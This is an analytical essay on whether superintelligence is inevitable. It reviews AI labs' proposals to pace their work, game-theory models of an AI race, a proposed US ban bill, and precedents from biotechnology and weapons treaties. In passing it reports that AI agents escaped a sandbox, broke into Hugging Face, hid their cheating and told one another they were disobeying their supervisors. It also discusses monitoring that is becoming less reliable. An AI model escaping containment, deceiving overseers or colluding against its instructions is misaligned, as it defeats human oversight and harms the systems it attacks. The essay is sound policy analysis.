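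Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same objection on December 4. He said OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warned that if an agreement capped only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He also noted that each lab measures loss on its own code, so their scales don't match (The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026)).

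The second problem looks easier to solve than the first. An outside body could keep a secret collection of code, run every lab's pretrained models on it, and score them per character so that it wouldn't matter how each model divides text into tokens. The test would favor labs that train on more code, but it would be good enough to spot a large jump. No single score works as well for reinforcement learning, so regulators would also have to test what the finished model can do.

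Pachocki has since told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point". He and OpenAI have proposed that the first threshold depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing and why. Labs would stay below that threshold until their monitoring reached a concrete milestone. Neither Pachocki nor OpenAI has proposed a figure for the stopping point.

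This is a sensible first test, because a lab that can't tell what its model is doing can't check any other safeguard either. It may also be demanding, since Pachocki himself says OpenAI's main way of monitoring is already becoming less reliable. If regulators applied the condition strictly today, labs might have to stop roughly where they are now.

### The September pause

OpenAI offers its own conduct as evidence that labs need common rules. Altman and Brockman write that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the pause came after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training. Altman and Brockman conclude that without shared rules, careful labs get left behind.

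The pause shows at least that a leading lab can stop for a while without a treaty. How much it hurt OpenAI is harder to judge, because the company is the only source. By late November OpenAI had a score to publish for an internal model that was better at prediction than GPT-6.2, its newest release, so the pause hadn't kept it from moving ahead within about two months. Stopping was probably expensive, as OpenAI says, but it probably wasn't ruinous. A year-long pause might be.

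### Wang and "lazy thinking"

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued against inevitability more directly than any of his rivals. On November 22, after the news about the Riemann hypothesis, he said that treating superintelligence as inevitable was a "particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He urged the industry to leave its "default path" (Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

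This is hard to reconcile with the view of Wang's chief executive, Zuckerberg, who has written that the question isn't whether superintelligence will exist. Wang defended him by saying that Zuckerberg wants all labs to spend the vast majority of their compute on serving people instead of on recursive self-improvement. That would be a loose limit if a system can improve itself with a small share of the world's chips, as Zuckerberg's own figures suggest.

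Wang runs one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, so his remark also applies to Meta. If superintelligence isn't inevitable, Meta can't justify its work by saying that someone will build it anyway. It has to argue that the result is worth having, as Zuckerberg does at length. People can judge that argument on its merits once nobody is telling them they have no choice.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

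OpenAI's 2023 post rested on four premises and a conclusion about surveillance. They have had different fates.

| In 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| The upsides are tremendous | Kept. Building smarter AI is "imperative" |
| Superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year | Still true, but now also a reason to limit capability instead of compute |
| The number of developers is growing fast | Kept in a new role. Competition is now a reason for shared rules |
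| It is part of the technological path | Dropped in effect. OpenAI would "rather never build" it than lose control |
| Stopping it would take something like global surveillance | OpenAI asks labs to agree on limits. Amodei still calls a halt infeasible |

The fourth row matters most for the question of inevitability. A company can't sensibly promise never to build something under certain conditions, and ask every rival to promise the same, if it believes the thing will arrive whatever anyone does. OpenAI has given up that belief, if it ever held it. Its argument from competition has also changed. In 2023 Altman and his co-founders cited the number of developers as a reason stopping would be so hard, while in 2026 he and Brockman cite competitive pressure as a reason the developers need an agreement. The facts about competition are much the same as in 2023 and have always supported both conclusions.

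The 2023 post already suggested a cap on yearly growth and an international inspectorate, so this is at most a partial reversal. The post also called for the public to set the bounds for AI democratically, as The Decoder reported at the time, and in 2026 OpenAI still says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

The newer proposal is more specific about measurement. It has a unit of measurement, published scores and a first condition, none of which OpenAI had in 2023. But it is vaguer about outside verification. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included an inspector, whereas The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of the company's November essays.

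The change in tone is some evidence, though not strong, against inevitability. People who run frontier labs know the technology and their competitors well, and in the past they had a commercial reason to say that nobody could stop them. They give up that excuse when they say that an agreement could work, but calling for limits can also be convenient for them.

### A limit without a number or an enforcer

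Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI has a fair defence for not giving a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the labs, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. If he is right, any figure chosen now would be a guess. But a lab that can't predict what a model will be able to do at 0.70 also has no grounds for assuming that 0.70 is safe. That is a reason to stop at each step until the safeguards are ready, which is OpenAI's second principle, and to keep the steps small.

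Downes's complaint is about limits that "evolve". Plenty of effective rules loosen as evidence comes in. A medicines regulator, for example, may approve a drug for adults first and for children later, but the regulator doesn't sell the drug. If the labs themselves decide when confidence in their safeguards has grown enough to raise the limit, they will tend to raise it whenever it starts to cost them money.

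The lack of an enforcer is therefore the more serious problem. Embedded evaluators would solve part of it. Anthropic has already begun working with some, and Kaplan included them in his reply to Pachocki. They could confirm a score or report that a lab had crossed a threshold, but they couldn't fine the lab or make it stop, and a lab that found them troublesome could end a voluntary arrangement. Only a government can compel a lab to comply, which is presumably why Altman said in December that governments would have to set the limits.

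#### Fourteen days

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who objected to Bostrom's paper, thinks Amodei's version is far too weak. After the September essay, he compared the labs to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, when the only safe thing was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 50 was too generous and that he should have written 85.

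He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off and before AI reaches the most dangerous levels, which he considers optimistic. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, less than a quarter of the low end of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September to work on alignment. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the period he wants in law, would total 12 to 18 months, which is about what he asked for. Both totals overstate the time gained, because staff and older models continue the research while the newest model is kept out of it.

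Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and an experiment, and says the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026)). His reasoning also explains why the voluntary delay is shorter than the 90 days a law would impose. A lab that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals three months with each model, while a law would delay every lab equally. The 14 days is therefore closer to an estimate of how long Anthropic can wait alone and stay competitive than to Amodei's estimate of what is safe, and Häggström is right that this is very little time.

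#### Who gains from pacing

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes manifestos by technology executives, objects to the people making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and adds that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he notes that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

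A slowdown suits whoever is ahead. Amodei counts among its attractions that labs could pace themselves "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, is blunter about Altman and sarcastically implies that he is in a position to do something about the pace himself.

The single-actor claim is an obvious answer to Landymore's joke, since Altman can slow only OpenAI. Karpf's objection is harder to dismiss, but a rule can be good even if it serves its author's interests. An agreement that lets everyone keep their place is also much easier to sign than one that requires the leader to give up its lead. Karpf's objection does show that outsiders should write the terms. Amodei's stated position is consistent with that, since he asks for legislation and independent evaluators.

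His company's lobbying has been less convincing. On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under discussion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed. To block a model, the government would have had to persuade a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which is very hard to prove when experts often can't measure the danger until after the fact. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this last part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

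A company might draft a modest bill because it thinks Congress will pass nothing stronger, which was a reasonable view in 2026. Still, the bill came only five weeks after Amodei had told the world that it must slow down. The principles he published at the end of November include a compulsory waiting period, and Anthropic's next proposal to Congress will show whether it is prepared to lobby for one.

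## The case that superintelligence is a choice and can be prohibited

Under most of the labs' 2026 proposals, someone would still build superintelligence, but later and after more tests. Other people want governments to prohibit it, but they first have to answer the objection that a ban is futile because superintelligence is coming anyway. Alexandr Wang of Meta has called that view lazy thinking, and several writers outside the labs have tried to identify the errors in it.

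### Where the reasoning slips

The journalist Garrison Lovely published *Human-level AI is not inevitable* in 2025 and reprinted its opening in his newsletter, Obsolete. He begins by asking whether anyone should be building AI, given that the heads of the top labs believe it might drive humanity extinct. Perhaps the most common reply, he writes, is that AGI is inevitable because it is too useful not to build. People inside the labs add that if they don't build it, someone less responsible will.

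That reply combines the strong claim ("too useful not to build") with the single-actor claim ("someone else will"). The single-actor claim is much easier to defend, since any lab can point to its rivals, and it makes the strong claim sound better supported than it is. A listener who accepts that OpenAI couldn't prevent AGI by closing down may conclude that nobody could prevent it. But many actors together may be able to prevent what one can't, just as voters together decide an election even though no single voter does.

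Lovely also recalls that in 2019 Altman told the New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible," consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. Taken literally, this is false. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which is possible but which nobody wants. Grace thinks this is the right comparison for anyone who is pessimistic enough about AI. If a machine would probably kill its builder, people have no deep economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because the glory would come sooner than the harm. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear power and human cloning.

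Fernando Borretti writes in *On Inevitability* (2026) that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and over a long enough future almost anything will happen. This lets people argue that machines will probably outthink us in a million years, so we should build superintelligence today. He compares this to deciding to die now because you will die someday. He proposes attaching a number of years to the word. Someone who thinks AGI is certain within five years should call it "5-inevitable", so that others can debate whether it will happen in that time.

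Borretti thinks the near-term claim is false too, because the industry is so concentrated. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He counts two frontier companies, both in one city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly. The few people who can do the work keep moving between the same employers, and the labs adopt new methods at about the same time.

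Borretti's count of two is too low, since Google and Meta also train models near the frontier, and he himself says China is in the race. A government could still list even a dozen organisations by name, but the list will grow as AI gets cheaper to build. Concentration is therefore a good reason to think that governments could stop superintelligence in 2027, but a much weaker one for 2040. Borretti is also too hopeful when he writes that the companies have little political power to oppose regulation, since they are already drafting bills for Congress.

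Grace also suspects that people who worry about AI habitually make the mistake of treating "any force that isn't zero" as if it were arbitrarily strong. They count a halt that can't last forever as no halt at all, and a regulation that would miss one dangerous project as worthless. She would rather they estimated how much each would help. Even a halt of a year or two might matter a lot, because safety research would continue, relations between countries change, and public opinion can turn quickly as evidence accumulates.

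She also complains about a double standard. People who spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness thought it was delusional to try to coordinate many people. Coordination is hard, but it isn't obviously harder than designing such a machine.

A careful opponent can accept all of this and still doubt that superintelligence can be prevented in practice. Bostrom and Dafoe, for instance, never confused one lab stopping with every lab stopping. Whether the United States and China would sign and keep an agreement is a political question that pointing out a fallacy can't settle. But anyone who doubts that they would has to give evidence about governments, beyond the fact that labs compete.

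### Grace's three races

People often call the contest to build AI an arms race, and Grace asks whether it is one. In her simplest model, two players each have ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither built.

In what Grace calls the suicide race, both players lose everything if either builds superintelligence. The players and their rivalry are the same as before, but neither has any reason to build it, even if the other might.

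Few people are that pessimistic about AI, so in her third version, building it has a 50% chance of destroying everything. If both players survive, they return to the arms race. The table shows what one player can expect.

| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

In this game, a player does better by building if the other builds (−6 against −10) and by holding back if the other holds back (0 against −1). Two players who trust each other can therefore both hold back, and neither gains by cheating.

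The result depends on the chance of disaster, p. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only if p is below 45%. If the other player is already building, joining in is worth −1 − 10p, which beats the −10 from staying out if p is below 90%. So below 45% this is an ordinary arms race, above 90% it is a suicide race, and in between each player does best to copy the other.

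Grace made these numbers up, and points out that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of the research. Suppose extinction is ten times as bad as losing the race, with a payoff of −100 rather than −10. Building alone is then worth 9 − 110p, which turns negative when p is only about 8%. The upper limit stays at 90%. Many people who work on AI put the risk of catastrophe between those figures. If they are right about the risk, and the payoffs are anything like these, the single-actor claim can be true even though a halt by both sides would hold.

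The two sides have to agree about p, though. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Someone who thinks this puts p near zero and believes he is in the first game, where stopping is foolish. He will also expect his rival to think the same. Much of the disagreement over whether countries can coordinate is about how dangerous superintelligence is. Borretti expects this disagreement to resolve itself, because if Americans can understand why building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, "so can China". His argument assumes that the evidence will be clear enough to convince both governments before either of them builds it.

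Grace also tried a more complicated model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is putting all its effort into speed. In the model, the other side should put all its effort into safety, although most people would say it has to race. This guarantees that it loses, but the rival then wins with half the safety work done, which is better than an even chance of either side winning with none done. Grace doesn't think much of her own models, and this one fails if the rival ignores the research. Still, the replaceability argument depends heavily on the intuition that a careful developer has to be in front, and modest assumptions are enough to reverse that intuition.

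### Who profits from the word

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, that talk of superintelligence is a strategy for gaining power. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." In his account, they warn of a terrible danger and present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it, which lets them ask for enormous investment and little regulation.

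Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, made a similar argument in an interview with the Carnegie Council. She attributes the idea that AI is unstoppable to the economic interests behind the race, and argues that people decide what to build and who benefits.

O'Sullivan includes international limits on the most dangerous AI research among the policies a democracy might choose, but he thinks warnings of extinction help the labs. In his view, they make the labs look important and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is timed by an algorithm. He traces these warnings partly to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now among the best-known advocates of prohibition. O'Sullivan and Yudkowsky could still support the same treaty while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

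He also doubted that the technology was close, noting that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century. That doubt is less convincing now. Within a year of the essay, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a safety exercise and broken into Hugging Face. But his account of who gains from the word "inevitable" doesn't depend on the technology being far off.

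O'Sullivan shows that executives have a motive for calling superintelligence inevitable. This gives us a reason to discount their word, but a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it.

How much to discount executives' claim that superintelligence is inevitable depends on how likely they would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a listener gives the claim even odds, and thinks executives would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from them should then raise the listener's estimate only from 50% to about 53%. The listener would do better to judge the argument about costs, rivals and enforcement than to focus on who is speaking. People with no shares in a lab make that argument too. The Algorithmic Bridge criticized OpenAI's post but still argued that coordination was doomed.

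### When a belief helps to make itself true

O'Sullivan's better argument is that predicting AGI attracts the resources to build it, so "the future narrows to match the prediction." Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers take jobs where they think the future is being made, and governments put off regulation because they don't want to hold back their own companies. Other kinds of AI then go short of money and talent.

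In Grace's table, if q is the chance that the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 5q on average and holding back is worth −10q, so building becomes the better choice once q passes 20%. Two players who each put the chance just above that can start a race that both wanted to avoid, even if neither thinks superintelligence is inevitable, and each will then feel that events have proved their suspicion right. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, q has to reach 92% before building is the better choice. People who mind extinction much more than losing can therefore hold back even when they distrust the other side a good deal.

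Borretti describes how believing that superintelligence is inevitable affects three kinds of people. A lab executive wants to build it first, with whatever safeguards are ready. A national security official wants to build it before China does. A safety researcher starts looking for a way to make it go well, without asking whether there is one.

His example is unemployment. If AI does every job better than people, the usual proposal is for the state to tax the AI economy and pay everyone an income. But the state would no longer need its citizens' work, and they could no longer go on strike, so the payments would depend on its goodwill. Researchers who take superintelligence for granted respond by designing laws and institutions to ensure that the state keeps paying. Borretti thinks no institution can do that for people who have become economically useless, and that the solution is to avoid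 creating such a world. He is too sure that institutions would fail, since democracies already pay pensions to many people who will never work again. But he is probably right that someone who considers superintelligence certain will spend very little time on how to prevent it.

Evidence that belief in inevitability weakens resistance is mostly indirect. Jacob Coxon says his colleagues at Anthropic accepted the race and tried to make their own part of it safer. That fits the argument well, but it is one person's account. Grace quotes a nationally representative British survey whose respondents felt they had no control over how AI develops. Some blamed the power of companies or the government, and some gave versions of technological determinism. That shows resignation is common, though people who feel powerless may still want their government to act.

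The closest experiment is evidence against this. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, gave about 2,400 American adults short texts in which experts predicted that AI would be able to replace many workers. The texts gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed, and their support for policies didn't change either. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

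The experiment varied how soon participants were told AI would come, but it told none of them whether AI could be stopped. Other surveys don't test the effect of believing AI is inevitable either. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which draws on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, examines whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI or banning some kinds of it, but not whether belief in inevitability does. If one paragraph about timing has no effect on the public, one paragraph about inevitability may not have much either. But O'Sullivan has in mind years of repetition, and the investors and officials he worries about are more likely to act on a forecast than survey respondents are.

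### A statement, a book and a draft treaty

The shortest proposal for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI research, both signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the statement in a draft bill, dated March 24, 2026, to stop the construction of new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

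The same draft bill quotes the open letter of 2023, which asked the labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs could have resumed after six months, but the ban proposed in the 2025 statement has no set end date.

Each condition could keep the ban in place even if the other were met. Frontier labs employ many of the relevant scientists, so they might produce something resembling a scientific consensus, but they would still have to persuade the public. If a spectacular cure won the public over, scientists could still object. Nobody has said who would measure scientific consensus or public support, or how large a majority either would require. A small group of sceptical experts could keep the ban going for decades, and some signatories would probably welcome that.

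Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went much further in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems without knowing what goals form inside them, that a system far more intelligent than people would pursue its goals at our expense, and that we would not get a second attempt. It would therefore make no difference whether a careful lab or a careless one built it first. In Grace's terms, they put p above 90%, where nobody gains by building even if others do. But stopping while others continue wouldn't save anyone, so they want a worldwide ban.

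Three years earlier Yudkowsky had given one of the bleakest versions of the practical claim. In a passage Grace quotes in her notes, he said people can't just decide not to build AGI, "because GPUs are everywhere" (GPUs are the chips used to train AI) and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. He thought restraint by the leading developers would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. His argument can also be read as a list of what a treaty would need to cover.

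Under the institute's draft treaty, from November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track the chips that make large runs possible, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI. The drafters concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign the treaty, and that new training methods could make it less effective.

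The treaty's stated aim is to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. Soares isn't against superintelligence as such. Borretti quotes him calling an aligned superintelligence "our best bet" for filling the universe with flourishing. Borretti objects that people with such hopes will never conclude that it can't be done. That may be true of some of them, but Soares wants superintelligence banned despite having those hopes.

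Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes a milder proposal in *Keep the Future Human*. He calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and wants hard global limits to keep AI's general capability at about the human level. A large industry could still make tools for medicine, research and consumers. He admits that this requires international cooperation, but less than one might think. Companies would find these limits easier to accept than the institute's treaty, since they could keep improving their products for a while. But the limits would also let companies get much closer to superintelligence, because human-level AI is AGI, and AGI might be able to do the research that leads to superintelligence.

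### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, turned the idea into a bill. They announced it on September 3, 2026, in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and released the text on September 23. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, explains the bill's penalties and the agency it would create. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the later text.

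| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Cover any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Ban | Permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy such a system |
| Pause | Immediately stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new department has its staff and has set clear rules |
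| Agency | Create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with an expert advisory board, to monitor frontier systems, license their developers and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | Commit the United States to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere |

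A corporate death penalty usually means the state dissolves the company. Sanders and Casar say the prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. It didn't yet have a number when Roll Call covered it on September 23, and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposes any "globalist scheme to control" AI. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will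 have to reintroduce it.

Some lab employees support it anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and objects to gambling on the outcome. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, expects the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the effort fails, Sanders evidently believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy.

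#### Would it ban today's AI?

The sponsors' first definition covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have made AGI illegal too. By September 23 they had narrowed it to systems that outperform humans in most domains.

This is an improvement, but it doesn't specify which humans a system should be compared with. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind used the median person as their standard for AGI. If a court used that standard, a prosecutor could argue that some models on sale today already break the law, since most people can't write software or prove theorems. If the standard is the best expert in each field, the ban might not apply until very late in AI development. The second half of the definition is even harder to apply, because no regulator can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

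The sponsors therefore also rely on warning signs. Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Today's frontier models probably have at least one of these. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive people would take the leading models off the market. Casar may intend a narrower reading, because he says the bill wouldn't pause all AI and he is hopeful about medical breakthroughs.

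The threshold for the pause, 10^25 operations, is also low. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4's training, which OpenAI finished in 2022, took about twice that many. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10^26, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

In reply to worries like these, Grace argues that regulators who don't understand a technology are bad at speeding it up, but they slow things down every day without trying. Someone who mainly wants delay can therefore accept a clumsy definition. It would deprive the public of some useful products, but a definition that is too narrow could do much more harm.

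Her reply works better for a licensing rule than for a criminal law. A company can cope with a vague licensing rule by asking the regulator. An engineer who might go to prison for 20 years needs to know beforehand what is forbidden, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make this clear. The charter system could solve this problem if the crime were building advanced AI without a charter or breaking a charter's conditions. The department would then face the hard question of what counts as superintelligence before anyone started training, and the engineer would only need to check that the company had permission.

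#### Who controls the enforcer?

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have inspectors inside every frontier lab and could decide which companies exist. A president who controlled it could grant charters to friends and withhold them from critics. Its staff would also know more than anyone else about how to build the most capable systems. If the government banned everyone else from building superintelligence and then built it in secret, it would create the monopoly that Zuckerberg fears.

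The draft treaty raises the same worry between countries. The United States and China would lead a coalition with a say over how other countries use advanced chips, and a country such as India or Brazil might question their right to that role.

Supporters can answer that somebody will hold a lot of power either way. If a lab builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, its executives will have more power than any regulator ever had. O'Sullivan, who also distrusts concentrated power, complains that a small group of technologists already makes these decisions, and a department would at least answer to elected politicians. He would add citizens' assemblies and public ownership of some computing. The power to forbid superintelligence is also less dangerous than the power to build it, provided that the ban applies to the enforcer as well. Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity"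 may develop superintelligence. A sceptic should first check whether that includes the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and who could audit them.

#### A ban that only the law-abiding keep

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. They apply the single-actor claim to a country, arguing that American labs would obey the pause while Chinese labs kept going, so the most careful developers would drop out of the race.

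Casar answered that no other industry gets to regulate itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against leaving safety to the labs, but it doesn't address the point about China. A better answer is that a ban in the United States would cover most of the developers at the frontier, if Borretti is right about how concentrated they are. Chinese labs would need time to catch up, and they would no longer have American models to learn from. The ban would therefore delay superintelligence by at least the length of the American lead, which Trump says is large. What happens after that depends on whether the United States has used the time to get an agreement.

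Americans often say that they would slow down if it weren't for China. Grace argues that if they mean it, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose a joint slowdown and the Americans would accept. She thinks people overlook this because they plan on behalf of their own country and treat the other one as a fixed obstacle.

Congress could also pass the ban now and have the permanent part take effect only when China adopts an equivalent one. That would meet the industry's objection and give American negotiators something definite to offer. But it would also give China a veto, and in the meantime it would do nothing about labs that are already building. Waiting for China makes little sense for Yudkowsky and Soares, who think any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% has much more reason to wait,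 because the outcome of the race would still matter a great deal.

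## Has humanity held back from powerful technologies before?

Grace's caviar machine is a counterexample to the rule that whatever is possible gets built. People have also held back from useful technologies, which contradicts a more serious version of the rule, that useful technologies always get built because somebody will want the money or power. But these exceptions help the case for banning superintelligence only if the technologies resemble it, and most of them were far less tempting.

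### Cloned and edited babies

In 1996 researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists have since cloned cattle, dogs and monkeys, but thirty years later nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Dozens of countries forbid human reproductive cloning, though no binding global treaty does. The United Nations adopted only a vaguely worded declaration in 2005.

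People gave up little by not cloning humans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried the same with people could expect miscarriages and sick babies. Couples who can't conceive can use IVF or donors. Human cloning shows that a possible technology can stay unused for decades under patchy laws when hardly anyone wants it.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child will pass on, and could remove an inherited disease from a family for good. In October 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should edit the genome only "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Saez (2018) wrote in *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* that the news surprised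 the world just as governments were meeting in Egypt to agree on caution in synthetic biology, a related field. A third edited child was also born, and a Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison. For at least several years afterwards, no other scientist announced such a birth.

One man with a small team broke the rule, but the rule survived because the harm was limited to three children. If someone broke a ban on superintelligence, the harm might be too great for the ban to be restored.

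### The Asilomar pause

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). They worried that an altered gut bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the halt with graded precautions. Their guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East.

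The halt lasted about seven months, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory observed it. American regulators relaxed the rules within a few years, once the experiments had proved safer than people feared. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence sometimes cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but it is a better precedent for pacing a technology than for banning it. Biologists paused the research for a few months, wrote safety rules, and then went on to build an industry. Pausing was also relatively easy because the field was small, most of its money came from government grants that officials could withhold, and no company yet had a product to lose. AI last met those conditions perhaps fifteen years ago.

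### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. It did so partly on principle, but also because biological weapons are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the user's own troops, and because it already had nuclear weapons.

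The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. It employed tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front called Biopreparat and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which officials blamed on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after about 17 years of violations that the treaty had no inspectors to catch. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. South Africa also worked on biological weapons in secret in the 1980s, according to Think Global Health.

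The convention still did some good. Most countries have no biological weapons, and no state is known to have launched a large biological attack since 1975. But the Soviet violation did limited damage only because the weapons stayed in storage. A country that secretly built a superintelligence might lose control of it without deciding to attack anyone, so a similar violation could do far more harm.

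### Nuclear weapons

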